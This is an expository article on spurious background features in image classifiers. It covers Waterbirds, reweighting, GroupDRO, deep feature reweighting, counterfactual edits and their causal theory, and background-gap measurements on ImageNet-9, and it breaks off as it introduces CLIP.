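# Counterfactual image generation to break reliance on backgrounds and spurious features

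## Spurious features, groups and counterfactual images

Counterfactual image generation changes one aspect of a picture, such as the scenery behind an animal, and leaves the rest as it was. Researchers use the altered pictures to test and train image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to name what an image shows. Classifiers often pick up cues that merely accompany the object. For example, a classifier that has to tell cows from camels may rely on grass and sand, and will then fail on a cow standing on a beach (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*).

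### The Waterbirds training set

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a standard test case. Its images are made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water, and a classifier must label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

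Suppose a classifier has no access to the bird at all. It answers "landbird" whenever the background is land and "waterbird" whenever it is water. On the training set this rule gives 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 right answers out of 4,795, or 95.0%. It is also wrong on every single image in which bird and background disagree. Real networks are less extreme but fail in the same places, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found when they trained one in the ordinary way and broke down its test accuracy:

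| Group | Training images | Background-only rule, accuracy | Ordinary network, test accuracy (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Average, weighted by training share | 4,795 | 95.0% | 97.3% |

(Readers who check these counts elsewhere should know that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print the same four numbers with the two kinds of bird exchanged.)

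The water background is a *spurious feature*, a property of an image that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by the classifier, that uses a spurious feature. A dataset can contain a spurious feature without every classifier trained on it learning a shortcut. Background is one *factor* of the image, meaning an aspect that can vary separately. Other factors include object shape, texture and the presence of another object.

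A *group* is all images with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, which are rare in training because they break the correlation. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all groups, and *worst-group error* is 100% minus this. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background-only rule and 72.6% for the network in the table.

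Average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable, even where the worst-group figures are, because papers weight the groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets, so the background-only rule would get exactly half of those images right. When they reported an average, however, they weighted the groups by their share of the training set, which brings the rule back to 95%. Many later papers do the same, but Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy over the test images.

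### Remedies that reuse the existing images

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Write ℓ for the loss on one image, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and θ for the adjustable parameters of the network. ERM looks for the θ that minimizes the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

over the n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The two minority groups supply 240 of the 4,795 terms in that sum, so a shortcut that fails on them costs little.

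*Reweighting* gives the existing images of rare groups more weight, or samples them more often, without making new ones. If group k has nₖ images, the usual weight is n/nₖ, and the objective becomes

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (n/nₖ₍ᵢ₎) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where k(i) is the group of image i. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. All four groups carry equal total weight, and the background-only rule, right on two of them and wrong on the other two, drops to 50%. Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images.

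Idrissi and colleagues compared both versions, and also tried balancing only the classes, which doesn't require knowing the backgrounds. Class balancing corrects for waterbirds making up only 23% of the training images. It does not change the correlation between bird and background, since 95% of the birds in each class still have their usual background.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (GroupDRO) replaces the average by a maximum. Other researchers had already proposed it for different shifts between training and test data; Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious features in large neural networks and gave it a new training algorithm. With Lₖ(θ) for the average loss in group k, GroupDRO seeks the θ that minimizes maxₖ Lₖ(θ). In practice the algorithm keeps a weight qₖ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights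 of the groups with high loss, by a rule that Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write out as

qₖ ← qₖ exp(η Lₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(η Lⱼ),

where η is a small step size. Then it adjusts θ to reduce the loss under the new weights. To see the effect, start the four Waterbirds groups at 0.25 each, let the loss be 0.1 in the two majority groups and 2 in the two minority groups, and set η to 0.01. One update barely moves anything. After a hundred updates with the losses unchanged, each minority group has a weight of about 0.43 and each majority group about 0.07. In real training the losses do change, and the weight moves on to whichever group is doing worst.

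Minimizing the worst-case loss can give a solution that no fixed set of weights would give. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, they gave a counterexample with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

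GroupDRO and fixed weights can both fail because a large network can memorize all 4,795 training images. The loss then approaches zero in every group, including the rare ones, so changing the groups' weights has little effect. One network they trained with ERM reached 100% accuracy on every group in training but 60.0% on the worst group at test time. They therefore combined GroupDRO with either a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping. They also tried adding a term C/√nₖ to each group's loss, where nₖ is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune, reasoning that small groups are easier to overfit. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

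*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) starts from a different diagnosis. All the layers of a network except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer weighs those features to produce a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that ERM learns good bird features and merely gives too much weight to the background ones. They trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on birds against plain grey. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network whose training set had no minority images at all went from 38.4% to 94%. (All of these networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Waterbirds was not their only source of bird features.)

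DFR therefore trains a network with ERM, freezes every layer below the last, and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on the frozen features, using a small dataset with groups of equal size. The main version of the method builds this dataset from held-out validation images, taking all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others. It repeats the fit ten times with different samples and averages the weights.

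What each remedy costs depends largely on how many images somebody has to label by group, and when.

| Method | Group labels on the training images | Group labels on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | To choose settings, if worst-group accuracy is the aim |
| Class balancing | None | To choose settings |
| Group reweighting or subsampling | All | To choose settings |
| GroupDRO | All | To choose settings |
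| DFR (main version) | None | To retrain the last layer and to choose settings |

The right-hand column matters more than it may seem. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings such as learning rate and stopping time by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method, averaged over four datasets. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop with Just Train Twice, which trains without group labels by giving extra weight to the images that a first, briefly trained network misclassifies. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with settings tuned on group-labelled validation images and 62.5% with settings tuned for average accuracy.

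Reweighting can't add missing images. It makes the same 56 images of waterbirds on land count for more, and if that group were empty, neither reweighting nor drawing a balanced subset would work. Roder and Schweighofer point out that collecting the missing combinations can be prohibitively expensive and sometimes physically difficult, which is the main argument for generating them artificially.

### Two kinds of edit

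Editing a Waterbirds image can break the correlation between bird type and background in two ways. A *label-preserving counterfactual* changes a spurious factor but keeps the correct label, for example by putting a lake behind a landbird. A *label-changing counterfactual* changes the part of the image that determines the label, and therefore the label itself, but keeps everything else. Replacing a landbird with a gull in the same patch of forest is one example.

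Adding a copy of every training image with the background switched to the other type puts 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each background. The background-only rule then scores 50%, and the number of different waterbirds on land rises from 56 to 1,113. If the copies instead keep their backgrounds and swap the bird for one of the other kind, land has 3,554 birds of each kind and water has 1,241 of each. The rule again scores 50%, but now the two classes are equally common and the two backgrounds are not.

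A label-preserving edit keeps the original image's label, which stays correct as long as the edit doesn't damage the bird, but the new label on a label-changing edit is correct only if the generator has produced a recognizable gull.

### Strict counterfactuals and fresh samples

People use the word "counterfactual" loosely for any generated image with an unusual combination of factors. The strict sense comes from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, and it concerns one particular image: what would this picture have looked like had the background been water? In the notation of *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), an image is

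x = g(ε, pa),

where pa (for "parents") stands for the named factors that cause the image, here bird type and background, and ε for everything else about it, such as pose, position and lighting. The counterfactual is x* = g(ε, pa*), with changed factors and the same ε.

Because ε is unobserved, the procedure has three steps, which *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) sets out in their standard form. Abduction infers ε from the given image and its known factors. Action sets the chosen factor to its new value. Prediction runs g again with the inferred ε. A fresh sample with a chosen factor skips abduction and draws a new ε at random, so it might show a different landbird on a lake, in a different pose and light. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) makes the same distinction, in that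 a counterfactual applies the change to a given observation. Fresh samples can fill an empty group just as well, but they cannot provide the matched pair of images, differing in one respect, that a researcher needs to attribute a changed prediction to the background.

However, whatever the changed factor causes has to change with it, so not everything else can stay the same. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) illustrates the three steps by intervening on the stroke thickness of handwritten digits. In the model of *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020), thickness influences brightness, so a thicker digit should also change in brightness while keeping its identity and style. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022) gives the example of spreading a bird's wings, which means moving its limbs and altering its posture.

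The true counterfactual of a photograph does not exist, so researchers check generated ones indirectly. Rasal and colleagues test whether an edit that changes nothing returns the original image, whether changing a factor and then changing it back restores it, and whether a separate predictor can correctly predict the factor's new value from the edited image.

### Tools for making the edits

A *mask* m is a grid with 1 at the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying an image x by the mask pixel by pixel, written x ⊙ m, gives the foreground, and x ⊙ (1 − m) gives the background. People can draw masks by hand, and trained segmentation networks can predict them.

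A *composite image* is made by cutting an object out of one picture and pasting it onto another, as in Waterbirds. Composites are also used to measure reliance on backgrounds. A common measure is the *background gap*, which is accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. The background-only rule has a gap of 45 points on Waterbirds (95% minus 50%) when both classes are equally likely in the random draw.

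*Inpainting* fills a removed region of an image with plausible content. It can fill the hole left by cutting out an object, or it can keep the object and replace its surroundings.

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. During training, each improves in response to the other. Roder and Schweighofer chose a GAN for inpainting because a trained generator needs only a single pass per image.

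*Diffusion models* are trained to predict the random noise that has been added to images in varying amounts. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, often over dozens of steps. In a text-guided model, a written description steers each step. Sanchez and Tsaftaris run the process without randomness, first from a real image to noise, which preserves information about that image, and then back to an image, with a classifier guiding it toward the desired class. The first stage is one way of carrying out abduction. Their ImageNet examples are label-changing. If the guidance is too strong, the result can drift too far from the original.

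Rasal and colleagues report that diffusion models have gradually displaced GANs in image editing, but warn that text alone often gives too little control for counterfactual work. A mask adds some precision. Yadav and colleagues locate the bird with a segmentation model, protect its pixels, and use a text-guided diffusion model to repaint the rest from prompts such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest", making four versions of each training image. By the strict definition, the result is a hybrid, because the bird keeps its original pixels, including the light from the original scene, while the background is a fresh sample.

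## When changing one factor removes a shortcut, in theory

Whether changing the background removes a shortcut depends on how background and label came to be correlated. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) describe this with a causal graph in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. The label (cow or camel) determines the object's features, such as its shape. The surroundings determine the background's features, and object and background together produce the image. Label and surroundings don't affect each other, but they are correlated because a third variable, a *confounder*, influences both. In the cow example, the confounder could be the country where the photograph was taken, since Switzerland has more cows and pasture than camels and desert. In Waterbirds, it is the procedure the dataset's makers used to pair birds with backgrounds.

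### Drawing the background independently of the label

Write y for the label, o for the object's features, b for the background and c for the confounder. In this model, object and background are independent among images with the same label, so Bayes' rule gives

p(y | o, b) ∝ p(y) · p(o | y) · p(b | y).

The last factor is the background's contribution. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them, so a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. A large, sharp bird can outweigh that, but when the bird is small or blurred, the background determines the prediction. A network therefore lowers its average loss by using both the bird and the background.

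An *intervention*, written do(b), sets the background by some outside procedure, such as a random draw, and so cuts its tie to the confounder. The factor p(b | y) is then the same for every label and drops out. For the background alone, the change is from

p(y | b) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | b) to p(y | do(b)) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c) = p(y).

A lake in an ordinary photograph is evidence about where the photograph comes from, and therefore about the bird in it. If someone adds the lake at random, it is no longer evidence about either.

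Suppose an editor keeps all 4,795 birds and gives each a new background, choosing water with probability 26%, its share in the original set. The table compares the expected result with the previous section's equal group weights, scaled to total 4,795.

| | Original | Backgrounds redrawn | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 1,199 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 953 | 1,199 |
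| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 825 | 1,199 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 288 | 1,199 |
| P(waterbird given water) | 85.2% | 23.2% | 50% |
| P(waterbird given land) | 1.6% | 23.2% | 50% |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the same two percentages for the original data. Redrawing lowers the probability that a bird shown on water is a waterbird from 85% to the base rate of 23%.

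Giving the four groups equal total weight removes the correlation just as completely, but it makes each of the 56 waterbirds on land count about 21 times as much as an average image. Part of that factor comes from equalizing the two classes; weights that only reproduced the "redrawn" column would still need a factor of about 15. Equal group weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, from 4,795 images to about 650. The edited set has 825 different waterbirds on land, so it removes the correlation with more varied images, provided that the edits work.

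### When some of the edits fail

Suppose a share e of the edits leave the old background in place, regardless of the bird. Because old and new backgrounds contain water equally often, the probability of a waterbird given water is e · 85.2% + (1 − e) · 23.2%. The correlation coefficient between bird and background falls from 0.87 to 0.87e.

| Share of edits that keep the old background | P(waterbird given water) | P(waterbird given land) | Factor by which water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" |
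|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 29.4% | 21.0% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 35.6% | 18.9% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 54.2% | 12.4% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 85.2% | 1.6% | 19.0 |

Moderate leakage therefore does fairly little harm, as long as it affects both kinds of bird equally. But if an overly large mask leaves a strip of water around the legs of only the waterbirds, that strip identifies the class perfectly.

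The 50% row also describes the common practice of keeping the originals and adding one copy of each with a redrawn background. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) prove that intervening on the object, the background or both makes the two independent, and they propose adding images generated this way to the original data. The independence holds only among the generated images, so in the combined set water still raises the probability of a waterbird to 54%. Always switching the copy's background to the other type avoids this problem, because the copies then have the opposite correlation, which cancels the original one.

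Suppose a share d of the edits erase the bird but keep its label. If backgrounds are independent of labels, nothing in such an image indicates the label, so the best guess is "landbird". That guess is wrong for 23% of these images, so when d is 10%, errors are unavoidable on 2.3% of all edited images. If the failed edits instead turn the bird into the other kind, 10% of the edited images have a wrong label. Though small relative to the whole dataset, these failures are large relative to the group that matters most, waterbirds on land. At a 10% failure rate, the switched copies include about 106 failed edits labeled "waterbird" on land backgrounds, while the original data has 56 genuine images in that group.

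When both failures occur in the same edit, the image shows a lake with no bird but is labeled "waterbird", which teaches a model to predict the label from the background alone. If the failures are independent and each occurs in 10% of edits, both occur in 1%.

### What the edit has to satisfy

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which factor is spurious, that the edit changes only that factor, that the new values cover those the classifier will encounter in use, and that the factor is irrelevant to the label.

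Ilse and colleagues put the demand on the edit into a formula. If g is the process that turns background and object into an image, then

edit(g(b, o)) = g(do(b), o).

Editing a photograph of a cow to put a desert behind it must give the same picture as moving the cow to the desert and photographing it there. When this holds, edited images are as good as data from a real intervention. Ilse and colleagues concede that this assumption usually can't be verified in real applications.

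They tested what happens when it holds only in part, using artificial data with ten inputs, five that depend on the target and five on the spurious variable. Their "edit" added random noise to some inputs. Adding noise to all five spurious inputs reduced the error to that of a model trained without them. Adding it to at least three of the five was enough to beat training without noise, in some cases even when the noise also damaged inputs that depend on the target. An incomplete edit can therefore help, but not if it misses most of the spurious factor.

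Changing only one factor is a stricter requirement than keeping the label correct. An upside-down horse is still a horse, but animals in photographs are usually upright, and a network uses their orientation to recognise them. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their standard transformations together, instead of a selected few, average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.5% on rotated digits, from 74.1% to 65.4% on coloured digits, and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

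Their selection method trains a second classifier to recognize which source an image comes from, and picks the transformations that make it fail most often. On the coloured digits, it chose hue changes and small shifts in position. With the link between colour and label reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75%, because the designers had flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The method needs images from several sources, and the correlation must differ between them. It also does nothing to protect the object, since a transformation that erased the whole image would make the source classifier fail too.

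Swapping land and water backgrounds does not cover other settings, such as birds above a motorway. Ruoyu Wang and colleagues proved a result, which Reddy and colleagues restate, about when training on edited data yields the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss. For this to happen, some finite chain of edits must lead from any image to any other image with the same object features. Two types of background are far from enough for photographs in general, though they may be enough for the Waterbirds test set.

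### Predictors that do not respond to the background

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a condition on the predictor rather than on the data. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been with the spurious factor set to z and all else fixed. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. For Waterbirds, this means that changing the background must not change the prediction for any bird.

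Nobody observes both versions of a real photograph, so Veitch and colleagues derived what invariance implies for ordinary data. The result depends on the direction of cause and effect. Where the label causes the input, as a bird's species causes its appearance, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of the background among images with the same label. The ordinary network in the previous section fails this test, since it recognizes landbirds far less reliably on water than on land. Where the input causes the label, as when a review's text leads readers to vote it "helpful", and a confounder produces the correlation, the output must be independent of the spurious factor over the whole dataset. In tests on reviews with planted marker words, a training penalty that matched the causal direction reduced the share of predictions that flipped under an edit to 1.4%, while the mismatched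 penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best.

A model can pass the test without being invariant to the background. Suppose that moving landbirds from land to water changes a tenth of the model's answers from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. Accuracy is the same on both backgrounds, but a fifth of the answers depend on the background, which only pairs of edited images can reveal.

A second theorem shows why invariance is useful. It assumes that the training data and a new environment have the same causal graph and the same proportions of each label, and that they differ only in the confounder or in how the examples were selected. If the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training (squared error or cross-entropy) is also the best invariant predictor in the new environment. Waterbirds nearly meets the condition on labels, since waterbirds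 make up 23.2% of the training images and, by the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), 22.2% of the test images. When the input causes the label, the theorem needs further assumptions.

The best invariant predictor can be less accurate than a predictor that is not invariant. A swimming bird is very probably a waterbird in any environment, but swimming requires water, so an invariant predictor has to ignore whether the bird is swimming. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case loss over all such environments if two more conditions hold. First, every value of the spurious factor must occur with more than one label, which is true of Waterbirds because of its 240 minority images. Second, the correlation must be *purely spurious*, meaning that, given the background and the part of the image that the background does not affect, the rest of the image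 adds nothing about the label. Swimming birds violate this second condition, and an invariant predictor loses more accuracy when the background reveals more about how an animal behaves.

### Separating content from style

Pairs of edited images can do more than test a classifier. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what a network learns from pairs alone, without any labels. They call the factors that never change within a pair *content* and those that may change *style*. An encoder g turns each image into a list of numbers and is trained to minimize

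E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two versions of an image. The first term rewards equal features within a pair. H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the features spread over different images. Without it, an encoder that gave every image the same features would be perfect.

The theorem states that the best encoder retains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content itself implies. Its assumptions are:

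- Factors vary continuously, and different settings of the factors always give different images, in a smooth and reversible way.
- Practically every combination of factor values has a positive probability, however small.
- Content stays exactly the same within each pair.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and can then move to any value in at least a small range around the old one.
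- The training data are unlimited and the optimization finds the true minimum.

The theorem does not require content and style to be independent. Bird and background can be strongly correlated, as long as the correlation is not complete, so pairs can in principle remove a shortcut that balancing the counts would leave partly in place.

Real edits quickly break these assumptions. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object and compared changing a chosen factor in the renderer with applying ordinary transformations to the finished image. When they changed hue, position or rotation in the renderer, a simple classifier identified the kind of object from the learned features with a perfect score of 1.00. The score was 0.42 when they distorted the colours of the finished image, and 0.14, chance level for seven classes, when they used small crops. Combining crops and colour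 distortion brought it back to 1.00. Rotating the finished image also moved the object, so the features lost information about position as well as rotation.

In this theory, content is whatever the edits leave unchanged. If the edits never change the birds' perches, the perches count as content, and the theorem does not guarantee that a model will avoid using them as a shortcut.

### Generators that learn from confounded data

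All of this requires a tool that can separate object from background. A tool trained on the biased dataset may learn the bias. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbird examples have water backgrounds, so a generator that learns what "waterbird" means from that dataset will mostly produce water backgrounds when asked for a waterbird.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, measure the confounding between two factors using mutual information, which is how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. In their causal model, the confounding is exactly twice the mutual information. On Waterbirds, knowing the background removes 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the kind of bird.

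Their own generator, CONIC, learns to change one factor by comparing two sets of images that have another factor in common. On Waterbirds, this would mean comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water, which differ mainly in background. CONIC builds on CycleGAN, which trains a pair of generators to translate images between two sets and requires that translating an image to the other set and back restores the original. Two additional pretrained networks penalize translations that fail to change the target factor or that alter the factor that should stay fixed.

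One of the two sets always consists of the rare images. On Waterbirds, the generator would have to learn from the same 56 images that reweighting relies on, and without them it would have nothing to compare. A generator already trained on photographs from outside the dataset avoids this limit.

Reddy and colleagues tested CONIC on handwritten digits whose colour or texture matched the label in 95% of training images but was unrelated to it in the test set. Line thickness was another shortcut, because the digits 0 to 4 were always thin in training and 5 to 9 always thick. With coloured digits on coloured backgrounds, an ordinary network reached 43.3% accuracy, and one trained with CONIC's images reached 92.4%. Adding images from a conditional GAN, which generates a digit of the requested class, lowered accuracy to 30.7%. Judging by its samples, the GAN had not separated digit from colour.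 A classifier trained only on the 5% of images that broke the correlation reached 17.2%. There were too few of these images to learn the digits from, though apparently enough for CONIC to learn how to translate one kind of image into another.

The gain on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is harder to interpret. Accuracy in recognizing blond hair rose from 70.6% to 79.6%, but the test set contained only blond men, so a classifier that simply predicted "blond" more often would also have improved.

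This experiment did not include reweighting. The 2023 paper by Reddy and colleagues did, in the form of extra copies of the images that break the correlation, and it trained its conditional generators on those same images. It reports average accuracy on test sets without the correlation:

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
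| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| Reweighting by extra copies | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| GroupDRO | 61.7% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Conditional GAN | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% |
| Conditional diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

The diffusion model beat reweighting on all three, by 5 to 17 points, while the GAN did worse than reweighting on all three. Generation under confounding is possible, but the choice of generator can matter more than the choice between generating and reweighting. The exact margins may be unreliable, because the rows may not all come from the same set-up. Several results, including the GAN's 17.5%, are identical to those in the 2022 paper, but the ordinary network's score on coloured digits rose from 46.4% to 69.8%.

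### Extra images or matched pairs

Edited images can enter training in two ways. The simpler one adds them to the dataset with their labels. The other adds a penalty whenever an image and its edited version get different outputs or features:

loss = average classification loss + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It requires matched pairs. Veitch and colleagues point out that it enforces counterfactual invariance directly, rather than through a statistical symptom.

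Edits that fail to change the background are a reason to prefer training on pairs of original and edited images, while edits that damage the object are a reason to prefer adding the edited images as extra data. Take a classifier that computes a score w₁h + w₂b, where h is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and b is +1 for water and −1 for land. Switching the background changes the score by 2w₂, so a penalty on the squared change within each pair averages 4w₂². If a share e of the edits leave the background unchanged, the penalty shrinks to (1 − e) · 4w₂² but is still zero only when the classifier ignores the background. As extra data, the same failed edits would repeat the old correlation and favor a positive w₂. Edits that erase the bird are mostly noise as extra data, but in a pair they add a term in w₁² to the penalty, which pushes the classifier to ignore the bird.

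There is little experimental evidence on the choice. In their 2022 CelebA experiment, Reddy and colleagues got 78.7% with the generated images as extra data and 79.6% after adding a loss on the outputs, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 1.2 points. The experiment only loosely tested matched pairs, because the loss drew together all images of the same class, not just each image and its edit.

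## Measuring reliance on backgrounds with edited test images

A researcher can test whether a trained classifier relies on backgrounds by replacing the background of a test image, keeping the object's pixels, and checking whether the prediction changes. If it does, the swap caused the change, but the reason may be an editing flaw, such as a rough edge around the object, rather than the new scene.

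### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of such images called ImageNet-9. They merged 370 ImageNet categories into nine coarse classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They chose coarse classes because they could only use photographs for which ImageNet supplies a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), and finer classes would have had too few of these.

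They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm that doesn't need hand-drawn masks. To get backgrounds without objects, they filled each bounding box with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They avoided learned inpainting because the network might have learned its own biases, such as filling a hole in a flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs.

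The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks (a standard image classifier) on the original test images and seven altered versions. One was trained on unaltered photographs and the other on objects placed on random backgrounds. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

| Test images | Object | Background | Trained on unaltered photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
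| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Same-class background | Pasted | From an image of the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Random-class background | Pasted | From an image of a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Next-class background | Pasted | From the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Foreground only | Pasted | Black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background only, tiled | Covered with scenery | Unchanged | 40.5% | 14.6% |
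| Background only, blacked out | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Background with silhouette | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 42.2% | 26.7% |

The first network correctly classified 40.5% of the images with no object in them. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone did slightly better on the original photographs, at 42% to 49%. Not all of this accuracy comes from scenery, because a silhouette shows the object's shape and a rectangle shows its size. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

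Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 18 points on random-class backgrounds and by 22 points on next-class backgrounds, but lowered it by 13 points on the original photographs, where the background is usually a helpful cue. The first network classified 35% of the test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background. The original background caused it to misclassify an object that it otherwise classified correctly in only 3% of the images.

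Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made a classifier predict the background's class. Backgrounds from insect photographs alone did this for two thirds of the non-insect objects, and the most effective one did it for 52% of them. Because the search needed only one such background per object, 87.5% is not the classifier's failure rate on unusual backgrounds, and adding more backgrounds to the search could only raise it.

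### How to read the background gap

For the network trained on unaltered photographs, the background gap is 73.8% − 53.6%, or 20.2 points. The gap is measured from the same-class row, where the objects are also pasted, because pasting can itself cause errors by leaving rough edges and traces of the old scene. Two other ResNet-50 networks show how much this matters. One was trained on all of ImageNet's classes, and the other on only the nine coarse classes, using a larger set of photographs than the network in the table above.

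| Trained on | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Original minus random | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine coarse classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |

The same-class control shows that 14 of the 20 points the ImageNet network loses come from the pasting, or from scenery that fits the class but not the particular animal. Without this control, the two networks would appear to depend on backgrounds about equally.

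Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet gives a smaller gap. Splitting the nine classes into 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and using up to sixteen times as many images hardly changed it.

The gap is a difference, so it can shrink for the wrong reason. Four networks from the same experiments illustrate this:

| Trained on | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
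|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 73.80% | 53.58% | 20.22 |
| Random-class backgrounds | 71.33% | 71.53% | −0.20 |
| Objects on black | 47.63% | 35.88% | 11.75 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 48.49% | 53.28% | −4.79 |

Random-class training narrows the gap in the desired way, raising accuracy by 18 points on random backgrounds and lowering it by 2.5 on helpful ones. Training on objects against black makes the network less accurate than the ordinary one on both kinds of image, by 17.7 points on random backgrounds and 26.2 on helpful ones. The gap shrinks by 8.5 points only because the second loss is larger.

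The network trained on next-class backgrounds has a gap close to zero but depends heavily on backgrounds. It learned to associate each object with the next class's scenery, such as a dog with a bird's scenery, so it reached 78.1% on next-class backgrounds and only 48.5% on same-class ones. A small gap therefore means little unless both accuracies are reported with it.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the gap for ten networks, all from 2020 or earlier. It ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for those trained on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for those trained on the nine classes. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) still used ImageNet-9's random-class images, and other researchers have used the dataset to score classifiers trained on generated images, although it fails some validity tests as a benchmark for remedies. Most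 of the evidence on newer models comes from other datasets.

### Newer models on Waterbirds and generated dogs

CLIP is a family of models trained on images with their captions. A CLIP model turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. This lets a user classify images *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the dataset, by supplying the class names and choosing the one that best matches each image.

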